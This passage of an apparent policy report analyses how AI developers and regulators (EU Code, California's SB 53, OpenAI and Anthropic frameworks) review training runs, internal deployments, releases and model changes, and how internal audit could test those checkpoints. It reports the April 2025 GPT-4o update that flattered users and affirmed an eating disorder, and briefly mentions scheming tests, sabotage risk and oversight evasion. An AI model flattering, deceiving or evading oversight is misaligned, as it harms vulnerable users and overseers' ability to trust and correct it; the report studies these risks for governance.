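The restriction on the executive who supports and monitors could matter in practice. In October 2024 Anthropic made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer. If he counted as that executive, the company could not rely on the presumption and would have to name someone else or defend its arrangement on other grounds. A similar rule might have helped at JPMorgan in 2012, where some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, though having a separate job does not guarantee that someone will speak up.

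Boards must also ensure that the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a safety reviewer who suspects that a test was too weak can't rerun it if the product team has booked all the machines.

But the Code does not connect these roles to the decision to proceed. The rule on proceeding binds the company as a whole, and the company may choose who applies it. The executive who supports and monitors does not have to approve anything, and the head of research can find the risk acceptable. The company has to describe its decision process to the AI Office, so an official could notice that the second line had no part in it. The Code's list of who might hold these responsibilities includes internal auditors only "if available", so a company without any can still sign.

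Outside groups already use these provisions as a reference. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code's measures on go/no-go decisions and on responsibilities with the frameworks of five developers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code and includes a section on risk responsibility.

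### California's law and its followers

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls the law the first of its kind in the United States. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Companies that develop such models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a framework describing how they approach ten matters. One is how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a frontier model or to "use it extensively internally". This covers two of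 the three checkpoints, internal deployment and public release.

The companies must also comply with the framework they publish. A developer that writes "the safety board approves every model before staff use it" has created a legal duty for itself, and California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it breaks the promise. This makes a well-written checkpoint much more valuable, but gives lawyers a reason to make the text vague, because a promise only to "consider relevant evidence" is hard to break. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California faces as it implements the law. This choice may be the most important one for checkpoints.

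The statute also does not define "extensively." A company could argue that fifty engineers trying a model for a month is not extensive use, even if the model edits training code the whole time.

SB 53 has no rule about the decision to start a training run. It applies as soon as a company starts training a large enough model, which makes the company a "frontier developer". The developer's clearest duty at that stage is to describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety protocol, and a way to shut the model down, before they began training.

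California law requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a model. Large developers must include in it summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Making a model available to any third party for use counts as deployment, even if the release is labelled "experimental", unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after opening the model to the public, and a large developer that did the same with a new frontier model today would break the law. A trial on ordinary users, like Microsoft's in India, would also count as deployment if the model was large enough.

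Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A model that staff start using the day after a summary goes out could be in use for three months before the state learns of it. Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it, so that whole period could have fallen between two summaries. The public will not see the summaries, because the legislature exempted them from the state's public records law.

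Most of these duties fall on the company as a whole. Developers must describe their "internal governance practices", but they may choose their own reviewers and need not have internal auditors. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. Two other provisions may do more to protect a checkpoint. Employees must have an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations and serious dangers, so an engineer can report a team that skips a review the framework promises. A large developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework, so managers take a legal risk if they claim a review that never happened.

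Singer and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify". Because companies have much of the expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues also say California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. That seems right, because a regulator who reads only summaries will find it hard to tell whether a checkpoint works as described.

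Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's is the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the legal news site Mondaq. The Illinois measure is SB 315. A developer that has to satisfy several states will probably write one framework for all of them. If the other states follow California closely, the decision to start a training run will remain with the company.

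### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In outline, the accord is closer to the three lines than SB 53 is, because it includes an auditor to check the controls and a board committee that could receive the findings.

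The accord is voluntary, though, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". A signatory that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would risk its reputation but face no penalty under the accord. SB 53 might add some force in California, since a company that falsely claimed its risk controls had been audited could be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

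### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI, for example, turned these duties into company policy in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The document serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI designed it to meet baseline legal requirements, while the company's Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further.

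The new framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and "in some cases" to internal deployment, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI does not say which cases. To identify them, it would need to use its tiers for loss of control, which describe how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves AI. The framework's coverage of internal use therefore depends on some of its least settled thresholds. OpenAI is not to blame for the state of the science, but it could review more internal deployments until the thresholds improve.

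Training gets even less attention. OpenAI may run lighter tests at trigger points, and its two examples are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk has changed. The Code's drafters suggested other trigger points that would work during training, such as the amount of computing used or the stage of development. OpenAI does write that a model may be approved for "continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not name the person who approves this.

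OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on whether risks are acceptable, as it does under the Preparedness Framework. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk, and the company's lawyers manage updates to the framework. OpenAI also promises ongoing legal and compliance reviews and a yearly assessment of the framework, but it does not mention an internal audit function. Outside firms audit its information security, which provides useful evidence about how well it protects model weights but not about the quality of its launch reviews.

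| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Proceed with development only if risk is acceptable; no set test at the start | No duty at the start | Assessment may take place during development; no set review at the start |
| Internal deployment | Proceed with use only if risk is acceptable; lighter tests may be enough | Review as part of the decision on extensive use; summaries to the state | Some cases, for risks of evading oversight |
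| Public release | Full assessment, with a report to the AI Office | Review as part of the decision; public report by launch | Tests, advice from the Safety Advisory Group, no launch if risk is too high |
| First line | Executives who run research or products own the risk | Not specified | Not specified |
| Second line | An executive with no research or product duties | Not specified | Safety Advisory Group; legal and compliance reviews |
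| Third line | Head of internal audit or equivalent | Not specified | Not specified |

Only the EU Code provides for a third line, and its drafters left the design to each company.

### What internal auditors could test

Gomez and colleagues wrote their December 2025 paper partly to fill that gap. They found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance over AI developers' governance as a whole or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Outside groups mostly tested particular models.

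The paper also describes system-level audits, which examine the controls around a model, such as access permissions, logging, monitoring, protection of the weights and incident response. Auditors can use established cybersecurity methods, and their findings stay valid for longer than findings about a model because infrastructure changes more slowly than jailbreaks do. But a system audit can show only whether the company would notice a jailbreak, not how often jailbreaks succeed or whether the launch was a good idea. According to the paper, a mixture of model, governance and system-level audits is the most robust.

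The most useful part of the paper for checkpoints is its list of tests for each phase of a model's life. For governance, an auditor can look for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision. If there are none after several years, the company may have had only safe models, or the reviewers may always give way. The auditor could find out which by reading the cases that came closest to a threshold. The auditor can also search board and committee minutes for launches that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns.

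During development, auditors can verify cryptographically that the company shipped the version its safety staff tested. They could use the same kind of hash that Wang wants developers to file. A matching hash shows that the two versions are identical, but a mismatch does not show how much they differ, since changing one weight and training for another month would both cause one. OpenAI's practice of testing a variant that rarely refuses would also cause a mismatch, for good reasons. The company would need to record the differences that reviewers had accepted so that the auditor could look for any others. The auditor can also search the training code's history for undocumented changes.

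Before release, auditors can read the raw reports of people who attacked the model and check whether engineers fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the particular prompts. After release, they can check whether incidents led to real changes. Gomez and colleagues do not include separate phases for the start of a training run or the first internal use, so an auditor would have to add tests for both. The simplest test is to compare approval dates with the dates when large computing jobs started and when staff accounts first accessed a model.

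Legal oversight and internal audit of the checkpoints both depend on records. The paper gives an invented example of a finding in which a company's standard deletion schedule removed key data about an incident before anyone investigated it. Signatories of the EU Code must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and give those records to the AI Office on request. The records should also help internal auditors.

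### How often they could do it

Gomez and colleagues compare four ways to time audits. Yearly audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas, and suit governance and stable controls. Half-yearly or quarterly audits suit models and fast-changing controls, especially after an incident. There are few documented examples of these in any industry because each audit can take weeks of preparation, interviews and reporting. Ad hoc reviews respond to urgent problems outside the audit plan, such as a launch without the required safety sign-offs. In continuous auditing, software checks records as they come in.

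According to the paper, a rapid review takes six to eight weeks (42 to 56 days), and major models come out about every 110 days. That works out to about 3.3 releases a year, with a single rapid review filling 38% to 51% of the time between them. The table gives the same calculations for the other rhythms.

| Rhythm | Compared with a release every 110 days | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | About 3.3 releases per audit | Governance, stable controls |
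| Half-yearly | About 1.7 releases per audit | Models and fast-changing controls |
| Quarterly | About 0.8 releases per audit | The same, after a serious incident |
| Rapid review | Fills 38% to 51% of one cycle | One urgent question |
| Continuous | Covers every release, if the records are complete | Access, logs, version matching |

The 42 to 56 days are a rough guess for an AI company, because they come from a review of cuts to country allocations at the Global Fund, an international health financing body. An audit of dangerous-capability tests would probably need rarer skills and more negotiation over access. The paper's hypothetical audit plan sets aside 100 days for an audit of a company's tests for hacking ability, another 100 for its safety filters and 80 for its incident response. If these are days of one person's work, the three audits come to 280 days, more than one auditor works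 in a year.

Auditors therefore can't routinely examine each launch before it happens. To report before a launch, they would have to start six to eight weeks earlier, when the final version usually does not exist. Six to eight weeks is also one and a half to two times the 20 business days in the EU Code, and several times the week or so that OpenAI's staff reportedly had for GPT-4o. A new model takes the lead about every seven weeks, and if releases came that often, one review would hardly end before the next had to begin.

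An audit works better if it starts after a launch. A team that begins on launch day would report 54 to 68 days before the next launch, leaving managers about eight to ten weeks to repair the process. A released model could cause harm in the meantime, so this is a poor substitute for a good second line, but it can show whether the second line is effective.

Auditors can check every major release, since there are only about three a year. Internal deployments are more numerous, and auditors who check only a sample can miss violations. Suppose a company approved 40 internal deployments last year and staff got access too early in four of them. An auditor who checks ten at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. Automatically comparing access logs with approvals would find all four, provided that nobody can use a model without leaving a log entry. It would make sense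 to automate that comparison first and use the auditors' time for what a program can't easily judge, such as whether a reviewer's objection got a serious answer.

The audit plan also needs frequent revision. Internal auditing standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly plan with updates during the year the minimum for a leading AI company. They point to Anthropic, which reported in August 2025 that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work. An audit plan written that summer might, by the end of the year, have put far too little emphasis on cyber misuse.

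### Objections to internal audit

Few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Auditors from a bank may not recognise a weak test of hacking ability, and staff from the company's safety teams might be auditing controls they helped to build. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a company can keep its own chief audit executive and bring in outside specialists for particular audits, and they want a cooling-off period for staff who move into audit. A company can also change its arrangements over time, as Monzo, a British online bank, did when it outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and then moved most of it in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues' approach is good for system-level and governance-level audits but weaker for model-level audits, because the outside specialists may be the same few organisations that already test the developer's models, and they would then be checking their own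 earlier work.

Auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need, but every additional person who can reach the weights adds to the risk of theft. One proposed solution is to limit each auditor to the information their work requires, since different audits need different information. Governance audits rely mainly on organisation charts, minutes, interviews and incident records. Audits of models and the systems around them also need technical evidence, which can include the weights. For the most sensitive material, auditors can work for a limited time in a closed environment that logs everything they do and prevents copying. Apollo Research had limited access of this kind to the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini when it tested them for scheming. If even this is impossible, the auditors should give only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects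 their conclusions, though busy directors may not notice how this differs from ordinary assurance.

Audits also take up safety researchers' time, since they have to sit through interviews, find documents and track repairs. An ad hoc review may come when they are already dealing with an incident. The paper acknowledges that this limits how often anyone should audit the same team, and proposes reserving frequent audits for the riskiest areas and using automatic records where possible. The audits would still take up staff time, but as long as they look backwards, they have much less effect on launch dates. A company that worries about slowing its releases has more reason to object to a longer safety review than to an audit.

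The most serious worry may be false comfort, since a board that hears every year that its processes work could stop asking about particular launches. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where auditors later found that staff systematically failed to follow the company's documented procedures. They propose combining the three levels of audit and requiring evidence of what people actually did. This would catch a safety board that never met, or a tested model that differed from the shipped one. It would be less likely to catch a review in which everyone followed the procedure but nobody thought of the right test, which is also the hardest failure for the second line to notice.

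Outsiders may also see internal audit as "marking one's own homework". One suggestion is to add outside reviewers, as Anthropic did when it had METR review its 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR rated where the evidence was strong and where it was limited, which is more useful to a board than a simple pass. But it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the underlying evidence. An internal auditor with access to the logs could have checked some of those answers.

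## Changes and decisions that pass no checkpoint, 2025 to 2026

A developer can run good checkpoints for training runs, internal deployment and public release, and still make dozens of choices a year that change what its models do, or how closely anyone examines them, without passing any of those checkpoints. An internal auditor who compares approval dates with launch dates will miss decisions that the company didn't count as launches.

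### Where decisions slip through

Six kinds of decision are especially likely to escape review, in addition to internal deployment at companies that don't yet review it:

- Updates to a released model. The developer retrains a model that is already on sale and swaps in the new version under the same name, sometimes without announcing it.
- New tools or a longer running time. The weights stay the same, so their hash does too, but a model that used to answer questions for ten minutes can now work on the web for eight hours.
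- Weaker safeguards for chosen customers. Security firms and biologists have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifier guards, the filters that block dangerous requests.
- Models that someone has judged too minor for a full review.
- Early promises. A company may announce a launch date, or sign a contract for computing power that makes sense only if the next training run starts in spring.
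- Changes to the review rules, which can remove the need for a review or lower the standard for passing one.

Early promises are easy to overlook because they look like marketing or procurement. They leave the later checkpoint in place but make refusing approval very difficult, as it was for GPT-4o's reviewers in May 2024. Anthropic has one of the few written links between business commitments and safety review. Its Responsible Scaling Officer checks major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with its policy. A company could go further and make delivery to customers conditional on safety approval, so that a refusal would not breach the contract. It could also plan other uses for its computing power in case reviewers stop a training run.

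### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling it out on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for and received affirmations that celebrated hunger.

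OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For each, researchers tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them. This time, the adjustments included a new reinforcement learning reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

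OpenAI did review the update. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. It mostly used its tests for deception and false statements to track progress, and they did not block launches. It had no launch test for flattery, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on the model.

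Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly reported flattery, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good numbers. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". It does not name the person or committee that decided. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that, days before the withdrawal, an OpenAI employee boasted on X that the company had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line so quickly.

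By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours and couldn't undo the advice people had already received.

OpenAI then promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat deception, false statements, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one. It would block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for flattery, let volunteers try models early in some cases, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle.

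The most important change is that a tester's unease can now stop a launch. OpenAI does not explain how much unease is enough, or who weighs it against good test metrics. Giving every tester a veto would probably go too far, since experienced testers often disagree about tone. Instead, a written objection from any tester could postpone the launch for a few days while someone looks for a test that would settle it. If the company launches anyway, a named person should record why. Such a delay might have been enough in April 2025, because a tester with two more days to try a few emotional conversations could well have found the flattery.

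OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but it still treats launches differently by size in other ways. It describes its safety testing in public system cards only for "big new launches", and checks for severe dangers such as help with bioweapons in "potentially frontier models". On 14 April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and according to TechCrunch a spokesperson explained that the model was not a frontier model. The missing card doesn't mean that OpenAI skipped any tests, and the judgement may have been right. But whoever decides that a model is not at the frontier also decides how much evidence the public sees, and perhaps which tests the model gets.

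### What counts as a material change

A company needs a rule for when a changed model has to go back to its reviewers. The rule can be based on computing power, the time since the last review, the model's test scores, or who has access.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy used two of these together. It called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with gains in efficiency, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase.

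Suppose a company fully reviewed a coding model on 10 January. It will review the model again when effective compute has grown fourfold, six months have passed, the model scores 60 out of 100 on a hacking test (it scored 41 in January), or a new group of customers gets access. The table shows which trigger would catch each of six changes on the day it happens, assuming nothing else has changed since January.

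| Change | Fourfold compute | Six months | Score of 60 | New customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February: brief retraining on users' ratings makes the model too agreeable | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 15 March: training on security puzzles, with 1.3 times the effective compute, raises the score to 63 | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| 5 April: the company opens the model to schools | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
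| 2 May: the model may work for eight hours instead of ten minutes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 1 June: thirty existing customers get a version without the hacking filter | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 1 July: a new version uses five times the effective compute and scores 58 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The compute trigger misses the March change because a small amount of well-aimed training can teach a specific skill. It can also miss gradual growth if the company compares each version with the one before. Three updates that each multiply effective compute by 1.7 together increase it almost fivefold, though no single update comes near fourfold. The company should compare each version with the last one that had a full review.

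The time trigger prompts no review on the day of any of the six changes, but the review it prompts on 10 July covers them all. By then the agreeable version would have been in use for 140 days, and reviewers would still have to think of testing for flattery.

The score trigger misses the May change because testers still give the model ten minutes. It misses the June change because testers had always run the hacking test without the filter, to see the worst the model could do. A company can lower the trigger score to allow for changes after the test, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers often leave out this safety margin.

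The access trigger is the easiest to fix. In the example, it counts only new customers. If it also covered the tools a model can use, how long it may run and which safeguards apply, it would catch the May and June changes. Those changes require no retraining, so engineers who think of a new version as new weights may not see them as changes to the model.

The remaining case, the February change, resembles the GPT-4o update. Catching it would take a different kind of trigger, such as any change to what training rewards. Even this would miss some surprises, so second-line reviewers also need the right to call in a change that no trigger covers, as they have at European banks.

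### When a company rewrites its own rules

Reviewers can hold a model only to the rules in force, which the developer usually writes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that in aviation the regulator decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable, whereas AI companies set their own limits.

On 15 April 2025, ten days before the GPT-4o update reached all users, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. This took the risk out of the process in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report before launch. OpenAI would instead handle it through its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion is a different problem from flattery, and there is no sign that the old rules would have caught the update.

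Anthropic made two revisions that spring. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of danger by the time it developed models at the current one. In May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the misuse it feared involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to give them that access than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may be right, but the company narrowed the standard in the same month that it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, which is awkward because outsiders can't tell whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change.

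The largest revision was version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Since 2023 the company had tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to what its models could do, and had pledged to pause if a model reached a new level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge. The safeguards that Anthropic thinks the most dangerous models need became mostly recommendations to the industry. Anthropic also published a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

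Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither situation covers the most likely case, in which several companies are at a similar stage and at least one of them is careless.

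Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

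The company also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic says it introduced the stricter safeguards in these cases as a precaution, but could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act.

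Some of the later safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. GovAI also reports the argument that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing it could force a pause.

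Critics mostly objected to how Anthropic had described the old policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, including when deciding whether to support it or work there. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In one exchange, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks companies should be held accountable for breaking their promises.

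Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He led the work on the new version but writes in a personal capacity. He accepts that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise. The written record partly supports him. The first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened this to cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI found that many people nevertheless read the pledge as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

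GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were at first somewhat negative about the change but became more positive. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also valued the new Risk Reports. They still worried that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Zvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly altering the policy just before a release.

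Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company could fail to make the world safer, and its critics are right that it let people believe it had promised more than it had. But for reviewers inside the company, the practical loss is that a refusal no longer has a set consequence. Under the old policy, a reviewer who found the safeguards inadequate could point to a rule that required a pause. Now the reviewer usually has to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that the risks outweigh the benefits, including keeping up with rivals.

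The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is better than letting managers change the rules alone, but the two people who propose changes also make the decisions about Anthropic's models. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a change only by the day it takes effect. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it came into force, so outsiders had no chance to object first.

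Four more versions followed in the next 134 days, about one every five weeks. Some changes strengthened the checks. In April Anthropic stated that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its formal commitments don't cover, and later that month it gave the Trust more power over outside reviews. Other changes affected the thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. Under the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but other factors keep overall progress constant. The company admits that this threshold has been difficult to define, so it may well need frequent revision. But because of the July change, reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same model in June and in July.

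California's SB 53 gives some protection by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But publication comes after the change, and the rule may not apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties.

A simple checkpoint for rule changes could require the company to publish any loosening 30 days before it takes effect, keep the old rules for every model already under review, and state which past decisions would have gone differently under the new rules. Changes that only tighten the rules could take effect immediately. A company that needs to loosen a rule can usually wait a month, and if it can't, it should explain why to the board.

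### Finding the decisions that nobody reviewed

The first remedy is an inventory of every model, version and special arrangement in use, with the person responsible and the date of the last review. SR 11-7, the withdrawn US bank guidance, called for banks to keep such a record of their models, including those still in development. An AI company would also need to list the thirty customers without a hacking filter, new tools, longer time limits, announced launch dates and large contracts for computing power. People can leave things off an inventory, but a reviewer can at least ask why something is missing.

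A second remedy is to review every change unless it falls under a written exemption, such as corrections to the user interface or server changes that leave the model's answers identical. The main benefit is that a change nobody foresaw goes to a reviewer by default, whereas it would pass unreviewed under the usual list of changes that need review. Each exemption should have an owner and an expiry date, and the second line should approve the list of exemptions, since product teams would otherwise keep adding to it.

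Some changes will still have to skip a review, such as an urgent fix to a dangerous flaw. The company can log each exception, recording who allowed it, what it covers, why it was needed, when it expires, and what extra precautions apply until then. Each exception needs an expiry date because it will otherwise stay in place until someone ends it. A board that sees monthly totals by product can also notice when one product accounts for most of the exceptions.

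Anthropic already does something similar in its Risk Reports. It describes noteworthy cases in which its precautions departed, even temporarily, from what the previous report described. It also reviews whether its decisions to deploy certain risky internal models between reports still seem reasonable. Both practices are good, especially the second, but they are slow. A report's coverage can end 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, so Anthropic could take up to about seven months to publish a departure that began just after the coverage ended. An internal log would record it much sooner.

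To check whether the inventory and the log are complete, internal auditors should start from evidence of what changed, such as release notes, server settings, access permissions, customer contracts and bookings of computing power, and work back to the approvals. If they only sample approvals and check that each was done properly, they will never find a decision for which nobody sought approval. Suppose an auditor finds 120 changes to live models in three months, of which 88 match an approval, 21 an exemption and 6 an entry in the exceptions log. The auditor can report the remaining five as a finding and ask whether the staff involved ignored the rules or, more likely, did not realise that the rules applied.

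One of Anthropic's roadmap goals is to keep comprehensive, central records of its critical AI development work and use AI to analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Matching the changes in these records against approvals could also show which ones had none. If an AI model does the matching, auditors should check part of its work by hand, because the records may include changes the model itself made.

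### Too many checkpoints

One objection to reviewing every change is that reviewers will soon stop checking carefully. A company that makes 300 changes a year and spends two working days reviewing each needs 600 working days of review, or nearly three full-time reviewers. If three of the changes are dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time. The reviewer may not hear about the three mistakes for months, if ever, and each careful review that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile.

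In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough tests and better methods. Anthropic had an interest in doing fewer assessments, but its explanation is plausible, and it is a reason for caution about the simplest version of the remedies above.

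One answer is to automate the easy reviews. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks in its products. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. These reviews cover product features at a social media company, so they are weak evidence about reviews of dangerous AI models. Dividing the work this way makes sense, but it makes the questionnaire the real checkpoint, because a team that doesn't see a risk will not report it. OpenAI's staff would probably have described the GPT-4o update, in good faith, as a minor improvement.

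A better arrangement would list every change in the inventory, run quick automatic tests on most of them, and reserve human review for changes that alter what a model can reach, which safeguards apply, or what its training rewards. If 30 of the 300 changes need ten days of work each, that takes 300 days, half the time of reviewing everything lightly. Reviewers could also fully examine a few randomly chosen changes labeled minor each month. This would show how often changes are mislabeled, and product teams would know that a minor label does not guarantee a quick pass.

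Companies also need to review small changes together. OpenAI tested its adjustments to GPT-4o one by one, and the trouble appeared only when they were combined. Approving each adjustment separately would not have helped, but a careful review of the finished version might have. Companies could therefore drop some approvals for individual adjustments, provided that somebody with the power to refuse carefully reviews the version that customers will get.

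To find out whether its checkpoints have become a formality, the company could record how long reviewers spend on each decision, how often they ask for more evidence and how often their answer changes a plan. If a checkpoint changes nothing in a year, the danger it was meant to prevent may no longer exist, in which case the company should remove it. The reviewers may also have stopped reviewing cases carefully. An auditor can usually tell which by giving two or three old cases to a new reviewer, without the original decisions, and comparing the answers.

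## Incidents in testing and new checkpoints on training runs, July to November 2026

Until the middle of 2026, AI developers mostly treated training runs and safety tests as research, so neither had to pass the kind of review that a launch did. OpenAI had one written rule that applied during development, in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. A model with High capability, meaning it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needed adequate safeguards before launch. For a model with Critical capability, meaning it could open up new routes to such harm, OpenAI also promised safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

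This rule has a gap, because a company may run its most dangerous test before it has any duty to take extra care. The company learns that a model is Critical by testing it, and testers switch off some of the model's usual safeguards to measure the full extent of its hacking ability.

Campos and colleagues, whose 2025 framework pairs risk indicators with control indicators, would start earlier and do most risk work in the planning phase, before the final training run. They argue that this is feasible and makes the work less of a burden. A team can then develop its tests on smaller models, decide which results would stop the run, and build the safeguards those results would call for. Once the final run begins, thousands of expensive chips are in use and a launch date may be set, so each extra day of review costs more. However, early planning relies on forecasts, and a team that expects a modest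 improvement may prepare for the wrong dangers.

### OpenAI's tests in July

OpenAI's hacking tests that summer covered two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy in a version with full safeguards. The other was a research model that only a few staff used and that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release review would have examined it.

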